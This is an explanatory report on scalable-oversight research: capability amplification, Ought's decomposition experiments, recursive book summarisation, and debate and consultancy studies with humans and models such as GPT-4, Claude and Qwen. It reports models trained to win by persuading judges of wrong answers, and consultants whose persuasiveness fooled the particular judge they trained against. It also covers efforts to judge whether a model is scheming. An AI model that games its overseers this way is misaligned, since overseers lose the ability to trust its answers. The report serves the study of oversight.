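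*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes that the parts of the proposal work together. Eliezer Yudkowsky found that Christiano's reply to each objection seemed to make another difficulty worse, and he saw no single concrete version in which the whole scheme worked. The size of the subtasks, for example, could create such a conflict. Small subtasks are easy to check but may leave out something important, and making them larger to keep the context makes them harder for a person to judge.

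The model's ability matters in several places. X has to answer the smallest subquestions that H can't answer alone. H′ has to imitate how a person splits questions, which might take a high-quality language model for realistic tasks, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. X might later choose the subquestions itself, and a poor choice could leave out the most important consideration. X also has to be able to learn to reproduce the team's answers, or the process can't be distilled.

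Unlike debate, amplification can in principle begin with a model that can't answer any questions, provided that H can answer the simplest ones alone. With language models, developers can start with a much more capable model. GPT-3 was very poor at arithmetic, but it could solve problems it otherwise got wrong when researchers at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, split them into smaller steps.

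### How errors accumulate

Suppose an answer depends on n sub-answers that must all be right. If each is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. The table gives this probability for 1,000 sub-answers. The last two columns give it when three or five copies of the model answer each subquestion and the majority answer is used.

| Reliability of one sub-answer | One copy | Majority of three | Majority of five |
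|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 99% reliability and no voting, the whole answer is right about once in 23,000 attempts. With 99.99% reliability, it is right nine times in ten. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred may look excellent on single questions but be useless as a component in a large tree.

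The 2018 experiments show a mild form of this. To answer a question at one level, the combined system needed several correct answers from the level below, so it was slightly less accurate than X was at that lower level. X, in turn, was always a little less accurate than the system it imitated.

The table overstates how much voting helps. It assumes that the copies make independent mistakes, but copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. If every copy gives the same wrong answer to just one subquestion in a thousand, the chance of a correct final answer can't rise above 37%, however many copies vote. On a question that most copies get wrong, voting makes the result worse. Votes are also hard to count when a question has many good answers, because two sound assessments of a transit design will hardly ever match word for word.

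Checking can also help. A checker that catches 99 of every 100 wrong answers and sends them back for another attempt would raise 99% reliability to about 99.99%. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a note on language models, argues that even a weak check can help if it is more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one and if repeated checks make largely unrelated mistakes. It argues that the second condition is harder for language models to meet. It cites the MAKER experiment, in which voting produced a million steps without an error on tasks where a program could verify each step.

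Christiano and colleagues built checks into their puzzles. To choose the next point on a shortest path, the splitting program obtained two suggestions, confirmed that each was next to the starting point and kept the closer one. When the sub-answers contradicted each other, it returned a question mark instead of guessing.

The arithmetic describes the worst case, in which every sub-answer has to be right. A 5% error in one maintenance cost will rarely change which transit design is better, but a long proof fails if one step is wrong. How reliable the model has to be therefore depends on how the person combines the answers.

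### Ought's experiments with people

Ought studied, without using machine learning, whether people can solve hard problems in small, isolated pieces. In an exercise called relay programming, each participant worked on a problem for about ten minutes and left notes for the next. Some participants spent their turns tidying the notes they had received.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that undermined these steps. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it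 was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, of which 24 were true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Accuracy was 65% when they judged the claim against quotations and 69% when they also had subclaims, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges with subclaims accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but only ten of the 24 true ones.

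Even this modest gain is uncertain, because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data. Three other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%, and the results don't show whether subclaims helped. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and when a claim needs every step to pass, one doubtful judgment can make a sound argument fail.

The mistakes were often due to missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review made clear that they were older and mentioned that one was a college graduate, but this evidence was scattered through the text, and the rebuttals could contain only short quotations. In another review, a whole paragraph conveyed that the film was good, although no single sentence did. Larger trees might have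 helped here, as Ought suggests, but the experiment went no deeper than two levels.

### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried the approach with language models in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into short sections, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book.

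People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was either a passage of the book or a set of shorter summaries. Nobody had to read a whole book, which would have made each training example more than fifty times as expensive to collect.

This was a simplified form of amplification. The researchers fixed the method of splitting, so neither the people nor the model had to choose good subquestions. They trained the model from the bottom of the tree up and left out the final distillation, which would have taught it to summarise a whole book in one step.

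The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and both rated the other summaries out of seven. The best version of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored six on just over 5% of its summaries and five on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

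Reinforcement learning from human comparisons improved on plain imitation by more in the 175-billion-parameter model than in the 6-billion-parameter one. In another test, a separate model answered questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. Its answers scored 21.0 on a measure of word overlap when it used the large model's summaries and 17.0 when it used the small model's. Two sizes are too few to show how far this trend continues, but the results suggest that a stronger model produces better results when the task is split the same way.

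Errors built up toward the top of the tree, and whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than any single step did. Training on the full tree did no better than training on one small part near the bottom, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suspected that each round of training changed the summaries passed to the upper levels, so the model kept receiving inputs unlike those it had been trained on.

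Some information never reached the top-level summary. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal because it hadn't seen the rest of the chapter, which makes his meaning clear. Other details were included when they should have been left out. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir, by a model trained only to imitate human summaries, two of the eight sentences were about a woman named Laura who had cancer. Wu and colleagues also point to books in which love or resentment builds up through small signs. Each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the book summary. Even a more accurate model would miss it without guidance on what to look for when writing the lower-level summaries.

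### Decomposition for oversight in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often have language models split up tasks to get better answers. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that use extra computation when a model answers, compares plans written by people with plans written by models. A software project, for example, can follow a fixed sequence of design, coding, review and testing. Fixed plans require less work from the model and give more consistent results, but they can't adapt to an unusual task. For oversight, a plan also has to help a person judge whether the final answer is right.

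Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with people recruited online. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them. People answered the parts where the model's stated confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers used this method on the 191 questions where the model was least confident of its overall answer.

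On this set, delegation raised human accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions requiring web searches, by 25 points on questions about long stories, and by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. But it lowered accuracy by about 42 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 191 questions came from eight datasets, so each figure is based on few questions. Across the full test of 952 questions, where the model answered nearly everything itself, human help raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.2%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

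Delegation made no difference on the three datasets about detecting deception. One task was to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. Given a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini split the task into questions about the gardening advice, none of which concerned the AI's behaviour. Because the mistake was in the splitting, even correct answers to every question would not have helped.

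Putting the answers back together can also be difficult. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how a developer might use AI-written research to judge whether the next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Irving, accept that splitting such a judgement is useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research, where experts may disagree even about the parts.

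They also argue that current methods, including debate and amplification, have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. A person who judged each paper well on its own could still be far too confident that the model is safe.

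Some researchers avoid splitting tasks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks that don't divide easily, in which experts rule out answers within their own fields. A heart specialist might be unable to name a patient's illness but be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as open questions which tasks divide usefully and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when dividing them.

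### Debate as one path through the tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In theory, the two methods can handle the same class of problems, PSPACE. OpenAI's "AI safety via debate" compares them by dividing amplification into three roles. An answerer gives answers, a questioner chooses subquestions and a checker combines the results. The answerer corresponds to one debater, the questioner to the opposing debater and the checker to the judge. However, the questioner learns by imitating a person's subquestions, whereas a debater learns by trying to win.

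Suppose each question splits into three subquestions, ten levels deep. The tree then has 59,049 questions at the bottom, and amplification relies on the answers to all of them. In a debate, Alice states her answer and her answers to the three subquestions. Bob picks the subanswer most likely to be false, and they argue only about that. After ten choices, they reach a single question at the bottom, which the judge can check. If a strong opponent can't find a path to a false answer, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound.

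Amplification therefore fails if errors in the tree accumulate uncorrected, whereas debate can tolerate many possible errors as long as Bob can find one that matters in the argument Alice actually makes. Both methods need lying to be harder than exposing a lie, which in debate means refuting it and in amplification means asking the question that would reveal it.

Amplification relies on a person to think of the relevant sub-questions. In the interview, Irving mentions experiments in which employers received identical CVs under different names and called back candidates with white-sounding names more often. People breaking down the question "should we interview this candidate?" might ask about education and experience but never about their own reaction to the name. The bias could then affect every sub-answer. A debater could point out this bias even if nobody else had thought of it.

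Debate can also take fewer steps than amplification because it has an opponent. If a person can compare only two holiday destinations at a time, amplification needs ten levels of comparisons to find the best of 1,024. In a debate, Bob can name a better destination than Alice's, but he has to know of one. Irving acknowledges that this advantage depends on very strong debaters. Amplification could gain much of it by training the questioner to catch the answerer's mistakes instead of to imitate a person, but the questioner would then need a strong debater's ability to find them.

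## What a model must be able to do before its debates are worth judging

A useful debater must find a real flaw and explain it in terms the judge can check. It must also keep track of a long exchange and answer what its opponent said. If it only repeats its first speech, the judge must settle the dispute alone.

### People in place of models

No language model could do all this when OpenAI proposed debate in 2018. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell wrote that debates in natural language were "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". They didn't want to wait for better models, because much of the uncertainty concerned the human judge. They proposed experiments in which two people debate and a third judges. These need no machine learning, so Irving and Askell asked social scientists to help run them.

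Irving and Askell also say that a useful test needs a question whose answer the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and a complete proof must be too long to fit in the debate, or one debater could write it out. The judge also needs some facts to check. If both debaters have seen the result of a coin toss and the judge hasn't, their arguments can't help the judge decide who is right.

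People are imperfect stand-ins for models. They may give themselves away by hesitating when they invent a lie, and an expert may know a subject well but have no practice at lying about it. Honest debaters could then win for reasons that wouldn't apply to a trained model. Honest experts can also lose debates they should win. In one informal trial, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice, and the judge sided with the liar. To explain a flaw clearly, a debater therefore needs some idea of what the judge is thinking, as well as knowledge of the subject. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

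### Written arguments that did not help readers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University tried a simple version of debate with human writers. They hired 14 experienced freelancers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each question about a story had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. A writer argued for one of them in up to 500 characters and attached up to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

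The judges were 194 people recruited online, who had 90 seconds to answer with the whole story in front of them. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments added. The quotations helped the judges find the right part of the story, but the arguments didn't help. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading.

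Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so nobody had pointed out the faults in either one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues thought this might explain the result, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) they had ten professional writers rebut the existing arguments. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the quotations. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Stronger incentives to abstain when unsure didn't make the arguments useful either.

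Bad writing is an unlikely explanation, since two reviewers gave a sample of the arguments an average score above seven out of ten. A more likely explanation is that the judges could search the story themselves. These experiments give little reason to use debate when the judge can look up the answer, but they did not include judges who had to rely on the debaters.

### Skilled people and GPT-4

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story from the judge and used questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely answer them. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including twelve members of New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. Consultants got twice as much space. The judge could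 question the speakers and decided when to stop.

The researchers ran the same formats with GPT-4 as debater or consultant, always with human judges. They collected 413 sessions.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
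| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Judges had almost no idea of the answer before the debate, so guessing would have given them about 50% accuracy. Debate between people raised their accuracy to 84%, although the debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

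Judges stated how confident they were and received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the session. A judge who immediately said "fifty-fifty" would score −1. The average score was −0.89 for human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 for the other three formats. Judges in those three formats were right more often than chance, but confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered their scores so much that they would have done better by immediately answering "fifty-fifty".

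GPT-4 was poor at finding new evidence and responding to the other debater's arguments, the two things that make an opponent useful. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated its own earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated how well the debaters responded to each other at 1.6 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 2.5 for people.

GPT-4's weakness at arguing also made consultancy look safer than it was with human consultants. Humans who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges made more mistakes when GPT-4 defended the right answer, choosing wrongly 26% of the time. They may have noticed its clumsy lies but still doubted it when it was honest. Its training to be honest and helpful may have made it a worse liar. A model that argues badly can therefore hide debate's advantage over consultancy, because it challenges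 its opponent weakly in debates and rarely misleads the judge in consultancies.

Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When they reviewed the human debates that judges got wrong, they found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them, and that the speakers had not properly answered each other in 21%. Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, though the researchers acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

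The numbers alone are weaker support, because although human debate clearly beat human consultancy, the difference between human debate and GPT-4 debate could be chance. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the study, so the participants differed between formats. People and GPT-4 also differ in much more than skill. Akbir Khan and colleagues later tested the trend using models of different strengths.

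### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had already studied how well models of different sizes could find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), they trained models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game, as shown by the king's name, "Minecraft Steve".

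In one study, people listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Those who also saw eight critiques written by a model listed about 50% more. Some of these flaws could have been trivial or wrong, so the study also used summaries in which people had deliberately hidden a flaw well. Readers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Unlike in a debate, nobody argued against the critiques, and readers had to decide for themselves which ones were sound.

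Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which people found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Larger models were still better at criticising their own flawed summaries. Their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of the task, and debate needs this to hold if each new generation of models is to check itself.

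Saunders and colleagues thought models had only recently become large enough to criticise realistic work. They did not treat the trend as a general law, since it was less consistent on puzzles such as addition and alphabetising words, and they didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning. People could also evaluate the summaries in about ten minutes without help, so the results may not carry over to work they can't evaluate unaided.

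Another test compared how well a model detects flaws with how well it explains them. The model wrote two summaries of the same text, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, with people assessing how serious each criticism was. The first method chose better summaries, which suggests that the model had information about their quality that its critiques didn't include. The difference stayed about the same as models grew. On addition and one reading test, however, critiques worked better than the model's own estimate.

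A larger critic may notice more flaws without getting better at explaining them. In a debate, noticing a flaw doesn't help the judge if the critic can't explain it, though it might still help a developer who can directly read the critic's estimate of whether there is a flaw.

### Five pairings of debater and judge

By 2026, language models could argue about difficult programs, so researchers could test which models helped a judge. Elasky and colleagues did this with 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic couldn't help merely by revealing text the judge hadn't seen. The proposer and the critic were copies of the same stronger model, and the study compared this setup with open consultancy.

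Accuracy can flatter a judge who approves nearly everything. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but no use at all. The researchers instead used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to approving right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Each kind of verdict gets its own score:

F1 = 2 × correct verdicts of that kind ÷ (all verdicts of that kind + all answers that deserved it)

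Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who approves everything gets 140/170, or 0.82, for approvals and zero for rejections, for an average of 0.41. A judge who approves 65 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones gets 130/150, or 0.87, for approvals and 30/50, or 0.60, for rejections, for an average of 0.73. In the table below, one point means 0.01 of macro-F1. Qwen models come from Alibaba, gpt-oss models from OpenAI and Opus models from Anthropic. A number followed by B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

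| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge's errors, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 | 19.5% → 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 19.2% → 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 30.3% → 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 | 18.1% → 16.9% |
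| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 23.6% → 22.4% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the last two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. The gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

Macro-F1 can rise because a judge rejects more answers, so the error rates are a useful check. They cover slightly different sets of problems, but they fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in the first three pairings, so the gain was real. Most of it came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, a mistake that does more harm in training than rejecting correct ones.

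The debater's lead over its judge at solving problems doesn't explain which pairings benefited from debate. Debate helped with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge. It didn't help with gpt-oss-120B, which led its judge by 8.7 points, or with Qwen3.5-35B, which led by 13.

The results did match how much better the critic was at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and Qwen3.5-35B was only 0.7 points better than the much smaller Qwen3-4B. These critics had almost nothing to add, although they solved the problems better than their judges did.

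The judge must also use the critic's advantage. The researchers had a Claude Opus model review the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had checked the answer for itself. Judges in the successful pairings had done so for at least 78% of these verdicts in every format. With gpt-oss, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and with Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These judges often summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them. No person checked the Claude model's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is large.

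Two transcripts show the difference. In the first, a program had to build a tree (a branching network of nodes) whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program accepted any total that was at least the number of nodes. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B went through the sample cases and approved the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that a tree with n nodes has a total of at least 2n − 1. For three nodes, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would accept 3 or 4. The judge worked through a small case of its own and rejected the program.

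In the second, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge never traced the code with that input. It replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

### How much one critique adds

In the successful pairings, almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only the proposed answer and that message did as well as judges who read the whole debate, and the two groups agreed on 94 to 99% of verdicts. Adding more argument without a critic did not produce similar gains. With a second consultant defending its own answer, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved by only 2.1 points, which could be chance, and Qwen3-4B got worse by 5.6 points.

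Some transcripts show why later speeches might be wasted. An Opus 4.6 critic claimed that a puzzle answer contained a 7 where it had a 6. The proposer quoted the row correctly, but the critic repeated its claim without rereading the grid. A Qwen critic skipped a step while tracing a correct program and, when the proposer pointed this out, repeated the faulty trace. Capable models in 2026 could still fail to answer an opponent's point. The finding that one critique is enough applies only to judging finished answers, because the researchers didn't train any models on the verdicts, so rebuttals might still matter in training.

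### An advantage over a particular judge

The researchers also changed the judge while keeping the debates the same. When Qwen3.5-122B judged arguments by copies of itself, it scored 0.805 in consultancy, compared with 0.692 for the smaller judge, and 0.837 in debate, compared with 0.833. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could find most of the flaws without the critic's arguments. With the simpler prompt, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

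Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They derived the condition from the same pairings that support it, so it still needs testing on others. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no advantage and the judge failed to check, so it is impossible to tell whether either problem alone would make a debate fail. Each debater and judge came from the same family of models and may have shared blind spots. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, so the results may not apply to debates where one side must defend a false answer.

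General ability probably matters too. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so the experiment can't fully separate the critic's advantage from overall ability. But Qwen3.5-35B gained a great deal from a critic when it was the judge, and gave Qwen3-4B no measurable help when it was the critic. A debater needs a usable advantage over its particular judge on the task at hand, which general ability doesn't guarantee. The researchers suggest testing, before relying on debate, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says, using questions with known answers.

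## Whether stronger debaters lead judges to better answers

Training rewards debaters for winning because nobody knows the correct answers to the questions judges need help with. The value of debate therefore depends on whether judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. If they do, a developer can improve the verdicts just by making debaters compete, but if they become less accurate, the same training teaches models to fool the judge.

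### Measuring skill without an answer key

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measure a debater's strength by its win rate, which is how often the judge picks the answer it defends. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the researchers have each pair of debaters swap sides and average the results. The debater with an average win rate above half is the more persuasive of the two. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a developer could run it even on questions nobody can answer.

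To compare many debaters, the researchers turn win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of debates, and a lead of 200 points means winning 76%.

Judge accuracy is measured in separate debates between two copies of the same model, one defending the right answer and the other the wrong one. A graph then plots judge accuracy against rating, with one point for each debater. Supporters of debate hope that accuracy rises with rating.

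The definitions don't guarantee that stronger debaters lead judges to better answers. A model has one rating when it defends right answers and another when it defends wrong ones, and judge accuracy depends on the difference between them. If the difference is 100 points, the judge is right 64% of the time. If the model gains 50 points on both sides, it beats more rivals, but the judge's accuracy stays at 64%. Accuracy rises only if the model improves more at defending right answers than at defending wrong ones. Right answers can therefore have an advantage at every level of skill without that advantage growing as skill increases.

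### Claude 2 in 2023

Ansh Radhakrishnan tested at Anthropic whether judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger, and described the results in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2. The debates used the hidden-text setting, with questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to respond to their opponents, so each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the speech that the judge preferred.

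Training made the debaters better at winning, as measured by their ratings, and best-of-N sampling raised those ratings further. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N speeches and the software keeps the one the judge finds most convincing. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no speeches stayed at about 67%.

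For any given judge, however, stronger debaters did not greatly affect accuracy. The improvement came from training the judge. Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the stronger debater argued for the right answer. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough for judge accuracy to rise with debater strength.

### An upward slope in hidden-text debates

A few months later, Khan and colleagues found, also with QuALITY, that stronger debaters led judges to more accurate answers. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used best-of-N sampling, and some revised their speeches after reading a critique. Debates lasted three rounds, and a tool verified the quotations. The researchers capped speech length because their model judge was biased toward longer speeches, so a debater could otherwise have raised its rating without arguing any better.

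Every model was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When copies of the same debater argued about a separate set of questions, judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating, and this held for three different model judges. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants led the judge to worse answers.

The strongest debaters and consultants, which used GPT-4-Turbo and picked the best of 16 speeches, gave these results:

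| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more (estimate) |

In 2023, a study by Julian Michael found GPT-4 to be a poor debater. He later told Quanta Magazine that models had become "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

There is less evidence that stronger debaters make human judges more accurate. In the main human experiment, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions, all with the same strong model arguing. People judged less accurately in a smaller experiment with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as the debaters, but it used different questions, which may have been harder. These two weaker debaters also led to similar accuracy, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart. What persuades a model may therefore not persuade a person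 to the same degree.

Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them and hadn't responded adequately to its opponent in 26%. A better debater could fix both faults, which gives some reason to expect judges' accuracy to keep rising as debaters get stronger.

The models' honesty training may also have contributed. Models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded, and on several other datasets the researchers couldn't prevent this by changing the prompt. If models always conceded when defending a wrong answer, judge accuracy would be 100%, but that wouldn't be evidence about debaters that try to win. The researchers chose QuALITY partly because a long story usually contains something that seems to support the wrong answer, which made concessions rarer. Their consultancy results suggest that some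 reluctance remained, because best-of-N sampling helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers.

### Smaller gains when the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held on other tasks. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. They hid a text from the judge in three of the tasks and hid nothing in the others, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images.

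With a hidden text, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. It never matched letting the judge read the text. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

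GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and there was no capability gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the debaters. Khan and colleagues saw something similar in preliminary tests, where Claude 2 answered general-knowledge questions no better after reading debates between copies of GPT-4 than it did alone.

Kenton and colleagues then plotted judge accuracy against debater strength, using five debaters and only their opening speeches. When the text was hidden from the judge, stronger debaters led to higher accuracy, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were close together and accuracy barely changed. Every debater did better when defending the right answer, but on these tasks that advantage did not clearly grow with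 strength. Choosing the best of four speeches raised a debater's rating but did not make the judge noticeably more accurate.

The flat line is weaker evidence against debate than it looks. The judge for this graph, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was as strong as the best debater and could work out many of the answers itself. It needed the speeches less, so differences between debaters could matter less.

A stronger debater can choose a better quotation, but it may not be able to make a judge follow a correct inference. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. The researchers suggest training models to judge debates, since developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

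### Training debaters to win

Best-of-N sampling only selects from speeches that a model can already write. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) changed the model itself. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read.

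At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The software played out the rest of the debate from each one and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side's answer. Training made the model more likely to write the speech that led to higher confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on people's verdicts from earlier studies. Without that training, it was overconfident and agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant had learned to persuade it.

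The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67% during the self-play training. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points over the same training, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. A consultant trained in the same way also became more convincing. The judge sided with it 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

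The debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training as before. The consultant seemed to quote less after training, though that change was barely distinguishable from chance. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. When GPT-4o, without special training, judged the same models, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Much of what the consultant learned seems to have worked only on the judge it trained against, whereas a debater's opponent could expose an empty speech by quoting better evidence.

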